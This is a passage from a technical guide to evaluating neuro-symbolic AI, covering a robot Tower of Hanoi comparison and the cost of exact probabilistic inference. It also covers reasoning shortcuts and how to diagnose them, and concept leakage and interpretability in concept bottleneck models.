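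The study also tested whether vision-language models could plan from pictures and written rules. GPT-5 produced optimal plans in 84% of 50 cases and invalid plans in the rest, while two much smaller models produced no valid plans. Duggan and colleagues did not combine GPT-5's plans with their controller. If that combination had succeeded 80% of the time on three blocks (0.84 × 0.95), most of the advantage over π0 would have remained without a symbolic planner. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its 16% failure rate may not apply to current models.

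### What each side knew

The neuro-symbolic controller's training data contained information about the rules of the game that π0 did not get, although nobody wrote the rules out. π0 only had examples of legal play. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a person labels each demonstrated move and matches identical positions by comparing pictures. The solver then assumes that the resulting map of positions and moves is complete and free of errors. Any move missing from a complete map is illegal, so the map implicitly contains the rules.

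The controller also had an easier movement problem, because at each step it considers only the relevant objects and their positions relative to the gripper, while π0 has to work from whole images. Duggan and colleagues don't state how many annotated images the object detector needed. For both reasons, the ratio of 50 demonstrations to 300 is a poor measure of data efficiency. Duggan and colleagues also don't state whether the 0.85 MJ includes training the detector.

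π0 had extensive pretraining on robot data, but its fine-tuning may have been poor. The standard software converted target positions into relative movements, although the demonstrations already contained relative movements. Duggan and colleagues kept this setting. They write that turning it off did not change the overall pattern, but give no figures.

Lorang and colleagues come closer to isolating the planner's effect. One of their baselines used one learned network to choose the moves and others to carry them out, with positions relative to the gripper. It failed completely at the Tower of Hanoi, even after 500 full demonstrations. This is good evidence for the symbolic design, though the baseline also lacked the filter that removes irrelevant objects, so the planner was not the only difference.

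The advantage may come from searching for a plan, whether or not people can read the symbols used. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot arm that solved the four-disc puzzle without named concepts or written rules. The system learns a set of distinct states from camera images, searches for the shortest path between them and steers the arm from one to the next. It trained on random legal play and completed 100% of the puzzle on average. π0.5, a newer version of π0, trained on excerpts of up to five moves and completed 3%. The rules were implicit in this training data too, because a symbolic program had generated only legal moves, and the search excludes transitions that never occurred in training.

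Duggan and colleagues give good evidence that their complete system is far better than this fine-tuned π0 at this puzzle and uses far less energy. The four-block result also supports the value of explicit planning. It is much less certain how much of the three-block gap, or of the energy saving, comes from the symbols. Some of the energy saving may come from network size, since a small neural network uses less energy than a large one even without symbols.

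*SkipVLA* (2026) better isolates the planner's effect on energy use, because it adds a classical planner to two existing VLAs and measures all versions on the same onboard computer. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the planner saved 52.4% of the energy with one VLA and 29.1% with π0.5. These savings are useful but much smaller than the nearly tenfold difference per three-block attempt in the Hanoi study. The *SkipVLA* figures also cover only successful attempts.

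Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* concludes that current language models and VLAs may be the wrong foundation for reliable, energy-efficient AI. An experiment with one VLA on one puzzle can't support a conclusion that broad. Duggan and colleagues also couldn't measure GPT-5's energy use, because it runs on OpenAI's computers.

### The computing cost of exact inference

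The robot's planner needs to find only one sequence of moves. A probabilistic system such as DeepProbLog has to add up the probabilities of all the concept assignments that fit a label. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example with three yes-or-no concepts, a, b and c, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. The rules require that a or b is true, and that c is true whenever b is. Four of the eight possible assignments obey both rules, and their probabilities add up to:

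0.3375 + 0.0125 + 0.1125 + 0.0125 = 0.475

With 30 such concepts, there would be more than a billion assignments. This calculation, called weighted model counting, is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem of counting the solutions to a set of easily checked conditions. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Training has the same difficulty. To adjust the probability of *a*, gradient descent needs the total with *a* true minus the total with *a* false, here 0.925 − 0.025 = 0.9, and each total is another weighted count. Compiled circuits help only if they don't grow exponentially. Marra and colleagues note that graphics processors can evaluate circuits faster but don't remove the computation needed to build large ones.

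Approximation can save time, but it changes what the system guarantees. Drawing random assignments gives the right answer on average, but if only one assignment in a billion fits the rules, finding it takes about a billion draws on average. Maene and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to compute an estimate that is very likely to have a small relative error. Sampling gets easier as the network becomes more confident. In MNIST addition with four-digit numbers, the estimates became useful after about 700 training steps. On large problems, however, the network may have to get nearly all the concepts right before sampling works.

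Faster methods introduce a systematic error. Fuzzy logic takes time proportional to the length of the rules, but treats connected conditions as if they were independent. Keeping only the most probable assignments underestimates the total. Maene and colleagues tested fast approximations on 33 problems that exact solvers handle easily, and none of the approximations could consistently adjust the probabilities to satisfy the rules. The problems came from a counting competition, so approximations may work better on practical tasks with simpler rules.

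A system may lose guarantees as its problems get larger. DeepProbLog's exact calculation gives a forbidden label a probability of zero, but a neural network trained to imitate that calculation might give it a small positive one. Marra and colleagues describe a safer compromise, an algorithm that keeps tightening proven upper and lower bounds until time runs out. They also point out that training can often use approximations that need little computation, while certifying a system's outputs may need much more. A fair comparison should state which method each system used in training and in prediction, how running time grew with the number of concepts, and how many cases timed out.

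## Checking that the symbols mean what their names say

Even a fair comparison of final outputs cannot show whether a system's concepts match their names. A network may classify pedestrians as red lights, and the car will still stop at the right moments. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, where the outputs are correct and obey the rules but the concepts behind them are wrongly grounded, meaning that they are linked to the wrong things in the world. Shortcuts are possible whenever developers train on labels alone.

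### Sixty ways to read two sums

In a reduced version of MNIST addition with only two kinds of training example, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network reads each image separately and can output any digit from 0 to 9. It could learn to misread every 2 as a 4, every 3 as a 1, every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6. The first sum would then be 3 + 6 = 9 and the second 1 + 4 = 5. Both totals match their labels, so training has no error to correct. Given a 2 and a 5, however, the system would add 4 and 6 and output 10 instead of 7.

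Marconato and colleagues use this reading as their example, but it is one of 60 that fit the training data perfectly. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, and any pair from the first group can go with any pair from the second, so there are 10 × 6 combinations. Only one of them is correct, and more images of the same two sums would not rule out any of the other 59.

New combinations of digits do rule them out. Suppose the training set also contains 2 + 4 = 6, and let *a* be the digit the network reads in an image of a 4. It must then read a 5 as 9 − *a*, a 2 as 6 − *a* and a 3 as *a* − 1. These are all digits only if *a* is between 1 and 6, which leaves 6 readings. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 to the training set forces the network to read a 2 correctly, so *a* must be 4 and only the correct reading remains.

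The full MNIST addition task has no shortcuts if the network reads the images separately, as it does in DeepProbLog. The training set then includes pairs of equal digits, whose sums range from 0 + 0 = 0 to 9 + 9 = 18 and are different for each digit, so they determine how the network must read every digit. Shortcuts return when the labels are less informative. Marra and colleagues describe a version with three images in which the system is only told that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that reads every image as 0 satisfies this constraint, because 0 + 0 = 0.

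### Pedestrians and red lights

In the driving example, pedestrians and red lights both mean "stop", so a system that confuses them makes no mistakes on ordinary roads. Suppose engineers reuse its concept extractor in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If a pedestrian steps into the road during an emergency and the extractor outputs "red light", the rules let the ambulance drive on.

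Counting the possible readings shows how much the emergency rule would have helped in training. The two concepts have four combinations: neither, a red light only, a pedestrian only, or both. The last three all mean "stop". A network that processes the whole image at once could report any of these three for each of them and still give the correct action. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings with no errors in the action, even if the training images cover all four combinations.

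If the training data also include emergencies, a red light on its own has a different label from the two cases with a pedestrian, so only 4 readings remain. When there is a pedestrian, the system may still be wrong about whether there is also a red light, but that mistake makes no difference under either rule. Whether a shortcut matters therefore depends on what people will later use the concepts for.

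### Why this check comes before the others

Someone who only needs accurate outputs that obey the rules, on inputs like the training data, can ignore shortcuts, but all four properties in this guide require more than that.

A shortcut makes an explanation misleading, as when the car stops for a pedestrian but reports a red light as the reason. It can also make a system fail on unfamiliar inputs or under new rules, as in the ambulance example. In a test of small-data learning, a system may reach high label accuracy after a few hundred examples without having learned the concepts. Shortcuts also hinder error recovery, because they cause no conflict with the rules on familiar inputs, and when a conflict does appear, the system may change the wrong concept.

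Formal verification has the same weakness. Engineers might prove that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for real pedestrians if the concept responds to something else.

### The formal definition and the four causes

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. For the simplest kind, let *g* be the true concept values behind an input, α(*g*) the values that the network reports, and β the rules that turn concepts into a label. The reading α is a shortcut if it differs from the truth for at least one *g*, and yet

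β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

The number of such shortcuts is:

Σ 1[β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data] − 1

The sum runs over every reading α that the network could learn. The bracket equals 1 if the reading gives only correct labels and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 excludes the correct reading. A task has shortcuts if the result is greater than zero. For the two training sums, the result is 60 − 1 = 59.

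The formula also contains the four causes of shortcuts, the first of which is the prior knowledge, β. Take two concepts, each either 0 or 1. If the label is twice the first concept, plus the second, each of the four combinations has its own label and no shortcut is possible. If the label instead records whether at least one concept is 1, three combinations share a label.

The second cause is poor data coverage, which means a reading has to get fewer values of *g* right. The third is the loss, the quantity that training minimises, because it determines which readings count as optimal. An extra penalty can raise a reading's loss even though all its labels are correct.

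The fourth cause is the family of functions that the network can learn. Suppose the label is the XOR of two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A network that processes both bits together can read each of the four combinations as either of the two that share its label. This gives 2⁴ = 16 readings that predict every label correctly, 15 of which are shortcuts. If the same network reads each bit separately, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1.

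Switching to another neuro-symbolic design does not remove these shortcuts. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning treat the rules differently when the network's concept predictions are uncertain, but in the same way when the predictions are certain. The four methods therefore have the same deterministic shortcuts, in which the network always replaces a given combination of concepts with the same wrong one.

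A network can also mix readings, for instance by giving two of them a probability of 0.5 each. Any two error-free readings can be mixed in infinitely many ways. But for probabilistic designs, Marconato and colleagues report that a task with no deterministic shortcuts has no mixed ones either. This result assumes that every input determines its concepts, that every combination of concepts determines one label, and that training finds the best possible fit to unlimited data.

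### No general guarantee from label accuracy

Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that no guarantee of the form "if the label error is below 1%, the concept error is below 5%" is possible for unrestricted networks. The theorem, which Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview, uses a quantity called knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that a label excludes.

In the two-concept driving task, "stop" excludes one of the four combinations and "go" excludes three, so the knowledge complexity is 2 if both labels are equally common. The maximum is 3, which would require every label to leave only one combination possible. Whenever the value is below the maximum, some network has zero label loss but unbounded concept loss. Concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true concepts, so it grows without limit as that probability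 approaches zero.

The theorem shows that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. Guarantees about the learned concepts are also possible for restricted networks. If a single network reads each image separately and each pair of equal digits has a different sum, a low label error implies a low concept error, so the digits can be learned from labels alone.

### How hard it is to prove that there are no shortcuts

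Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove three results about the computing effort involved:

- **Checking that a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete.** One wrong reading that fits all the constraints proves that a shortcut exists, and a computer can confirm it quickly. Proving that there are none means excluding every alternative, and no known method does this efficiently in the worst case.
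- **Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete.** Exact probabilistic inference runs into the same difficulty.
- **Finding a minimal repair is NP-hard.** The task here is to choose the smallest sufficient set from a list of candidate constraints, each of which fixes one or more concepts to their correct values.

Takemura and colleagues show that a quick test, swapping each pair of concepts and checking whether the labels still fit, can miss wrong readings of the symbols. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rule requires each digit to be one more than the digit before it, with 0 following 2. The readings (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy the rule, but swapping any two digits breaks it.

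These are worst-case results, and the check can be fast in practice. Takemura and colleagues tried it on eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. Every search took less than 0.6 seconds. In a version of MNIST addition with only even or only odd pairs, the program found 35 shortcuts, only one of which uses every digit exactly once. On two driving tasks and two tasks with geometric shapes, it stopped at its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. Those four searches used only two to eight artificial examples each, so a full training set might allow fewer shortcuts.

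Repair was less predictable. Fixing one or two digits was enough for the MNIST tasks, but one of the driving tasks, BDD-OIA, needed all 21 concepts fixed. On the other driving task, SDD-OIA, the repair program did not succeed within 100 rounds. This is puzzling because fixing all 21 concepts should, by definition, leave only the correct reading. The failure may therefore be due more to the program than to the task.

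### A diagnostic procedure

Before any training, the evaluator can take the first step, which is to list the rules, the possible concept values and the combinations that occur in the training data, and count the readings that fit. The rsbench suite includes a program for this, countrss, which translates the task into a logical formula and passes it to a solver. For larger tasks, it gives an approximate count.

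Bortolotti and colleagues show this with two rules about three bits. With complete training data, the rule "all three are 1" has 6 error-free readings, including the correct one, because the network can order the bits in 3 × 2 × 1 ways. The rule "an odd number of them are 1" has 24, because the network can also flip any two bits without changing the label. With a single training example, the second rule has 192 readings. The first has 48 if the example's label is "true" and 336 if it is "false", because far more combinations of bits make the rule false than true.

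If counting the shortcuts takes too long, finding one alternative reading is enough to show that the task is ambiguous. A particular system may not have learned a shortcut even if the task allows many, so the next step is to examine the trained system.

If there are no concept annotations, the evaluator can train several copies of the system from different random starting weights and compare their concepts on the same inputs. If two copies predict the labels equally well but assign different concepts to the same input, at least one of them has the concepts wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because training may produce the same wrong concepts every time.

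A small annotated sample gives a much clearer answer. Three measures are useful:

- **Concept accuracy** is the share of concept values that the system gets right. It can be misleading for rare concepts: if 5% of images contain a pedestrian, a system that never reports one is 95% accurate. The F1 score avoids this by combining precision (how many of the reported pedestrians are real) with recall (how many of the real ones the system reports).
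- **A confusion matrix** has a row for each true value and a column for each predicted value. Random errors spread across a row, while a shortcut usually puts most of a row into one wrong column.
- **Concept collapse** measures how far the system merges different concepts. It equals 1 − *p*/*m*, where *m* is the number of possible values and *p* is the number that the system actually uses. If four different digits come out as only three, collapse is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

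Collapse cannot detect every shortcut. The reading that turns 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 4, 1, 3 and 6 gets every digit wrong, but its collapse is zero because it never reads two different digits as the same one.

The sample needs enough examples of each important concept, and it should include cases where easily confused concepts occur separately, such as pedestrians without red lights. Thirty annotated pedestrians are a reasonable start. If the system misread 10% of pedestrians, a random set of 30 would include at least one error about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰).

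A poor concept score doesn't always indicate a shortcut. Suppose the label is the larger of two digits, and all digits are equally common. The label is then 9 for 19% of pairs and 0 for only 1%, so the system may learn to recognise 9 much better than 0 because 9 is the label more often. More training examples with the label 0 may solve that problem but would not remove a true shortcut.

The confusion matrix also shows whether renaming the symbols could repair the system. If the network always reports 8 for a 4 and 4 for an 8, swapping the two names is enough. If it reports 6 for both digits, renaming can't help because the output no longer distinguishes them.

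### What rsbench found

In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues tested five kinds of system on three rsbench tasks. The first is the even–odd version of addition. In the second, the system decides whether images of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. In the third, SDD-OIA, it decides which actions are safe in computer-generated traffic scenes. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten training runs, first for labels and then for concepts. The last column gives the label score after the researchers added an emergency rule to the driving task.

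| System | Even–odd addition | Shape patterns | Driving | Driving, emergency rule (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain neural network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.47 |
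| Network using CLIP features | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog's result on even–odd addition is the clearest example of a high label score with poor concepts. It scored 0.94 on labels but 0.06 on concepts, and its collapse of 0.61 shows that it used fewer than half of the digits. A low collapse doesn't prove that the concepts are good. On the shape patterns, Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of zero but a concept score of only 0.35.

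The concept bottleneck model computes its label from named concepts through a learned layer. It can have a separate problem called leakage, in which concept values carry hidden information about the label. It had the best concept scores on all three tasks, but the comparison favours it because it was the only system that received concept annotations, which covered only a few of the concepts.

The concept scores of the last two systems are less reliable because those networks have no named concepts. The researchers had to search the networks' internal activations for patterns that matched each concept, which adds noise. The network that used features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, lost the least performance under the emergency rule, despite a concept score of 0.43. Across these five systems, the concept score did not predict how much performance would fall.

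These figures also don't show how common shortcuts are in practice, because the benchmark's designers chose tasks where shortcuts are likely. The systems date from 2024, and a current pretrained model might extract the concepts much better. But the gap between label and concept scores is large enough to show that label scores can't be used in place of concept scores.

### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy targets one of the four causes. The two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, make it possible to compare several of them on the same problem:

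| Addition to the two training sums | Error-free readings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| A penalty if different digits share a reading | 36 |
| A second label: whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| A third sum, 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 |
| A second label: the product of the digits | 4 |
| Annotated images of a 4 and a 2 | 1 |

Even with both the sum and the product, the system in this example could still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, because neither swap changes a sum or a product. Marconato and colleagues, however, describe the two together as sufficient.

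**Processing each part of the input separately** is often the easiest remedy. In their 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on complete data for MNIST addition and a three-bit XOR task, and kept 30 nearly optimal runs of each. Between 83% and 100% of the runs learned a shortcut when one network processed the whole input, but none did when it processed each part separately. This only works if the input divides neatly into parts. A traffic scene does not, so developers would need an object detector, which makes its own mistakes.

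Separate processing also fails when important combinations are missing from the data. The same study trained the three systems on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with even digits and eight with odd ones. An even pair and an odd pair can have the same sum, as 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 do, so the network can mistake even digits for odd ones, and odd for even, and still get the sums right. The systems scored between 85% and 99% on labels but at most 0.3% on concepts.

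**Concept annotations** are the most direct remedy, though they were not always enough on their own. With annotations alone, DeepProbLog's concept score on the even–odd task was 0.1%. Adding a penalty for using some digits more often than others raised it to 88.0%, and Logic Tensor Networks reached 98.6% with the same combination. The semantic loss reached at most 61.5%, with annotations and a penalty for poor reconstruction of the input images. The theory counts only perfect solutions, and training may not reach one even if only the correct reading is left.

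In the worst case, annotation has to cover every combination of concepts, because a flexible network might recognise concepts correctly in the annotated combinations but not in the rest. Pretrained vision-language models can supply annotations cheaply, but studies from 2025 found that such models sometimes got even basic visual concepts wrong. Newer models may do better, and comparing their annotations with a small human-annotated sample can show whether they do. Another option is to give the system a few typical examples of each concept, called prototypes, and train it to classify new inputs by how similar they are to these prototypes. This needs far fewer annotations, provided that examples of the same concept form a recognisable cluster.

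**A second task** can be just as effective. In a 2023 test with a few digit pairs, systems that learned only addition had concept scores of about zero, while those that learned addition and multiplication together reached 98% to 99.8%. This approach requires a second set of labels, and some second tasks help much more than others, as the table shows.

**More specific rules** need an expert but no annotations. In the driving task, developers could add a rule that red and green lights are never on together. A system that reported pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appeared while the light was green. In MNIST addition, developers have no rule to add because the rule of addition is already complete.

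**Extra penalties** take little effort to add but are less dependable. A reconstruction penalty requires the system to rebuild the input from its concepts, which discourages it from merging different digits but not from swapping them. It is also impractical for complex street scenes. Smoothing keeps the network from putting too much probability on any one combination. This rules out deterministic shortcuts, but the network can still split its probability between two combinations with the same label.

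In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) put rules and constraints into a single matrix. They conclude that such choices about how the rules and the network fit together play a critical role in reducing shortcuts.

Results on real images are more modest. BDD-OIA consists of dashcam images annotated for 21 concepts. In the 2023 study, DeepProbLog scored 71.4% on labels and 39.4% on concepts. Adding concept annotations raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the label score to 68.2%. The penalty for uneven use of concepts raised both baseline scores, to 72.1% for labels and 48.1% for concepts. Even a concept extractor trained only on the annotations reached just 60.3%, so much of the remaining error probably comes from difficult images and faulty annotations. For left turns, the annotations often marked the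 relevant concepts as absent when they were present.

A sensible order is to process objects separately where possible, then add missing combinations to the training data, and then annotate the concepts that would be dangerous to confuse. Confusing two kinds of obstacle may never change how a car behaves, but confusing pedestrians with red lights might. These remedies are less effective when the system also learns its rules, because it can then combine wrong concepts with wrong rules, and even correct concepts do not guarantee correct rules. Language models that translate a problem into formal language can similarly reach the right answer with badly defined symbols.

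### Systems that signal which concepts are ambiguous

If some shortcuts remain, a system can at least show which concepts they affect. In the driving example, it should be confident about green lights and uncertain whether an object is a pedestrian or a red light. Ordinary neuro-symbolic systems tend to be confident in both cases.

One reason is that many of them treat concepts as independent once the input is known. Suppose two images show a 1 and a 0, and their label is "different". The label fits both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the system should give each reading a probability of 0.5. But if it treats the digits as independent, a 0.5 probability that each digit is 1 gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. Half of the probability then falls on (0, 0) and (1, 1), which don't fit the label. Training penalises this and pushes the network towards certainty about one reading, whether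 or not it is correct.

Marconato and colleagues describe two ways around the problem. The first, bears, trains several concept extractors and encourages them to differ in how they map inputs to concepts. One might report pedestrians as red lights and another might report red lights as pedestrians, but both have to recognise green lights. Averaging their outputs therefore gives uncertain predictions only for the ambiguous concepts, and the labels stay correct. Five to ten extractors were enough in experiments, although each adds to the computation needed for training.

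NeSyDM, the second method, trains a single extractor that fills in the concepts step by step, so that later values can depend on earlier ones. Its uncertainty estimates and its concept accuracy on unfamiliar data were at least as good as those of bears.

Both methods help developers decide what to annotate, but neither removes a shortcut. In experiments with BEARS, asking people to annotate the most uncertain concepts fixed shortcuts with fewer annotations than standard ways of choosing examples. A few annotations may be enough. In an example from Takemura and colleagues, a system has to learn the digits 0 to 3, using each exactly once, from the sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight ways of reading the digits fit both sums. Annotating the 0 leaves two of them, and annotating the 1 as well leaves only the correct one.

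## Measuring interpretability

People usually argue that neuro-symbolic systems are interpretable because they show the derivation, the chain of concepts and rules that leads to an output. For example, if a system adds digits shown in two images and gives "3 + 5 = 8", anyone can compare the digits with the images and check the sum, whereas a plain network outputs only the 8.

This argument has three premises: the derivation really produced the output, its symbols are correctly grounded, and a person can use the derivation. Any one can be false while the other two are true, so an evaluator has to test each separately.

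### Whether the derivation produced the output

In DeepProbLog and abductive learning, the derivation is part of the computation. A network trained with the semantic loss does not use its rules when it predicts, so changing a reported digit would not change the sum, and "3 + 5 = 8" would describe two outputs that happen to agree. Marra and colleagues see this as a reason to keep the symbolic part explicit, so that people can inspect how the concepts contribute to each prediction.

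Other methods extract rules from a network after training. Hitzler and colleagues note that these rules may capture only part of the network's behaviour. Even perfect agreement on ordinary inputs would not prove that the network follows the rules. For example, a car that brakes whenever it detects brake lights ahead will seem to obey "stop at a red light" wherever traffic queues at red lights.

Using rules at prediction time doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation either. A probabilistic system adds up all the readings that lead to a label, and a screen that displays only the likeliest reading can contradict the output. Suppose the extractor gives each of two images a probability of 0.4 for "1", 0.3 for "2" and 0.3 for "3". The likeliest reading is (1, 1), with a probability of 0.16, and its sum is 2. But three readings add up to 4:

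- (1, 3): 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12
- (3, 1): 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- (2, 2): 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

The three pairs that add up to 4 have a combined probability of 0.33, higher than that of any other sum, so the system outputs 4. "1 + 1" does not explain that output, and a complete derivation has to list all three pairs. With more concepts, the list can contain thousands of readings, and developers then have to choose between a complete derivation and a short one.

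### What a derivation leaves out

A derivation begins with concepts the extractor has already chosen, so it may show that 8 + 5 = 13 but not why the network mistook a 3 for an 8. Marra and colleagues write that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not by themselves explain how the neural part produced its symbols. Hitzler and colleagues therefore call hybrid systems "inherently partially explainable".

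This gap hardly matters for handwritten digits, because the user can look at the image. It matters much more for concepts that users cannot easily check, such as the grade of a tumour in a tissue sample.

The extractor can also reach a correct concept for the wrong reason. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six concept bottleneck models. On photographs of birds, five of the six got 95% or 96% of the concepts right. On artificial images that replaced one attribute of a bird with another, the models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and recognized that the old one was gone in 50% to 61%.

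These results suggest that the models had memorised which attributes go with which species. An explanation might then give a bird's white belly as the reason for its predicted species, when the network had inferred the white belly from the species.

Heat maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a concept, also gave poor results. On a dataset with small annotated object parts, only 5% to 10% of the contribution fell on the correct part. However, heat maps are imprecise. For one model and the same bird photographs, three ways of computing them put 22%, 28% and 65% of the contribution in the right place.

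### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

Leakage depends on how a concept bottleneck model passes its concepts to the learned final layer. "Hard" models pass each concept as yes or no. "Soft" models pass a score such as 0.83, and small differences between scores can carry information not described by the concept's name.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local tissue sample, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in its tumour-grade score. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

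Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with MNIST digits. They used equal numbers of odd and even digits but no 4s or 5s. They trained one network to output two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. Both concepts are false for every image, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

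The scores were informative because they reflected how close an image was to being a 4 or a 5. A 9, for instance, may score slightly higher on "is a 4" than a 0 does. The extractor was not trained to tell odd digits from even ones, so leakage can occur even when developers train it separately from the final task.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues had a model with only two of three independent concepts predict whether at least two of the three were true. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A network that received the true yes-or-no values of the two concepts reached 0.875. The soft model reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar pattern on artificial data whose concepts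 are irrelevant to the label, with high accuracy for soft concepts and about 50% for hard ones.

#### A leakage score

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a concept score reveals about the label than the true concept does:

leakage of concept *i* = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the model's score for the concept, cᵢ is its true value and y is the label. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. Averaging over all concepts gives the model's overall score, which lies between 0 and 1. A related measure, interconcept leakage, applies the same idea to the information that concepts carry about one another.

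In the odd–even task, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit, and the true concepts give no information about it. If the label could be guessed from a single concept score with 69% accuracy, with errors equally common for odd and even digits, that score would carry at least 0.11 bits about the label, and its leakage would be at least 0.11. A leakage score that looks small can therefore correspond to a large gain in accuracy.

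Accuracy scores can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models, one with 99.3% concept accuracy and 99.0% label accuracy, the other with 99.5% and 99.1%. They then gave each model's final layer the true concepts. The first model did as well as a layer trained on true concepts, but the second scored 30 percentage points lower than such a layer. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is useful as a warning but does not predict the size of the shortfall precisely.

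A low leakage score means little if the model does not use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores between 0.05 and 0.11 for three designs and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the label directly from the image, bypassing its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also treats such bypasses as a direct route for label information.

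*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a simpler test that needs no information theory. The evaluator shuffles the concept annotations among the training images and retrains the model. The annotations then contain no information about the image or the label, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage or a bypass.

#### What it costs to prevent leakage

Hard concepts remove nearly all leakage by this measure, but they can greatly reduce accuracy. Alshami and colleagues compared three hard and three soft models on three datasets:

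| Dataset | Label accuracy, hard models | Label accuracy, soft models |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% |
| Objects with annotated parts (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% |
| Objects with annotated parts (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, so the concepts can't distinguish most of the classes. Even a classifier trained on the true yes-or-no concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. About 60 percentage points of the soft models' accuracy must therefore come from information that the concept names don't convey. On the bird photographs, hard models were almost as accurate as soft ones. So a large accuracy gap between hard and soft models is a sign that the list of concepts is incomplete, and adding the missing concepts may be better than accepting the leakage.

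Hard, yes-or-no concepts may not fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless ones can together capture more about the input than the researchers expected.

A fixed rule such as addition cannot learn to decode hidden information, so leakage is mainly a risk in systems whose final layer is learned. Systems with fixed rules can still learn reasoning shortcuts.

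### Whether a person can use the derivation

A derivation can be correct and well grounded but still useless. Hitzler and colleagues describe a system that recommends the drug sunitinib for a cancer patient. Its explanation is that the patient has cancer, that anti-cancer drugs treat cancer and that sunitinib is an anti-cancer drug. Every step is true, but the same explanation would fit many other drugs. A doctor would learn more from a derivation stating that the patient has clear cell renal carcinoma, for which guidelines recommend sunitinib. A drug researcher would probably want to know the molecular mechanism instead. An evaluator therefore has to decide who the explanation is for before testing it.

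Even relevant explanations do not always improve decisions. Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite studies in which explanations helped novices work with AI but did not necessarily help experts. In other work they cite, people decided faster but less accurately when given explanations, and even unhelpful explanations risked making people trust a system too much.

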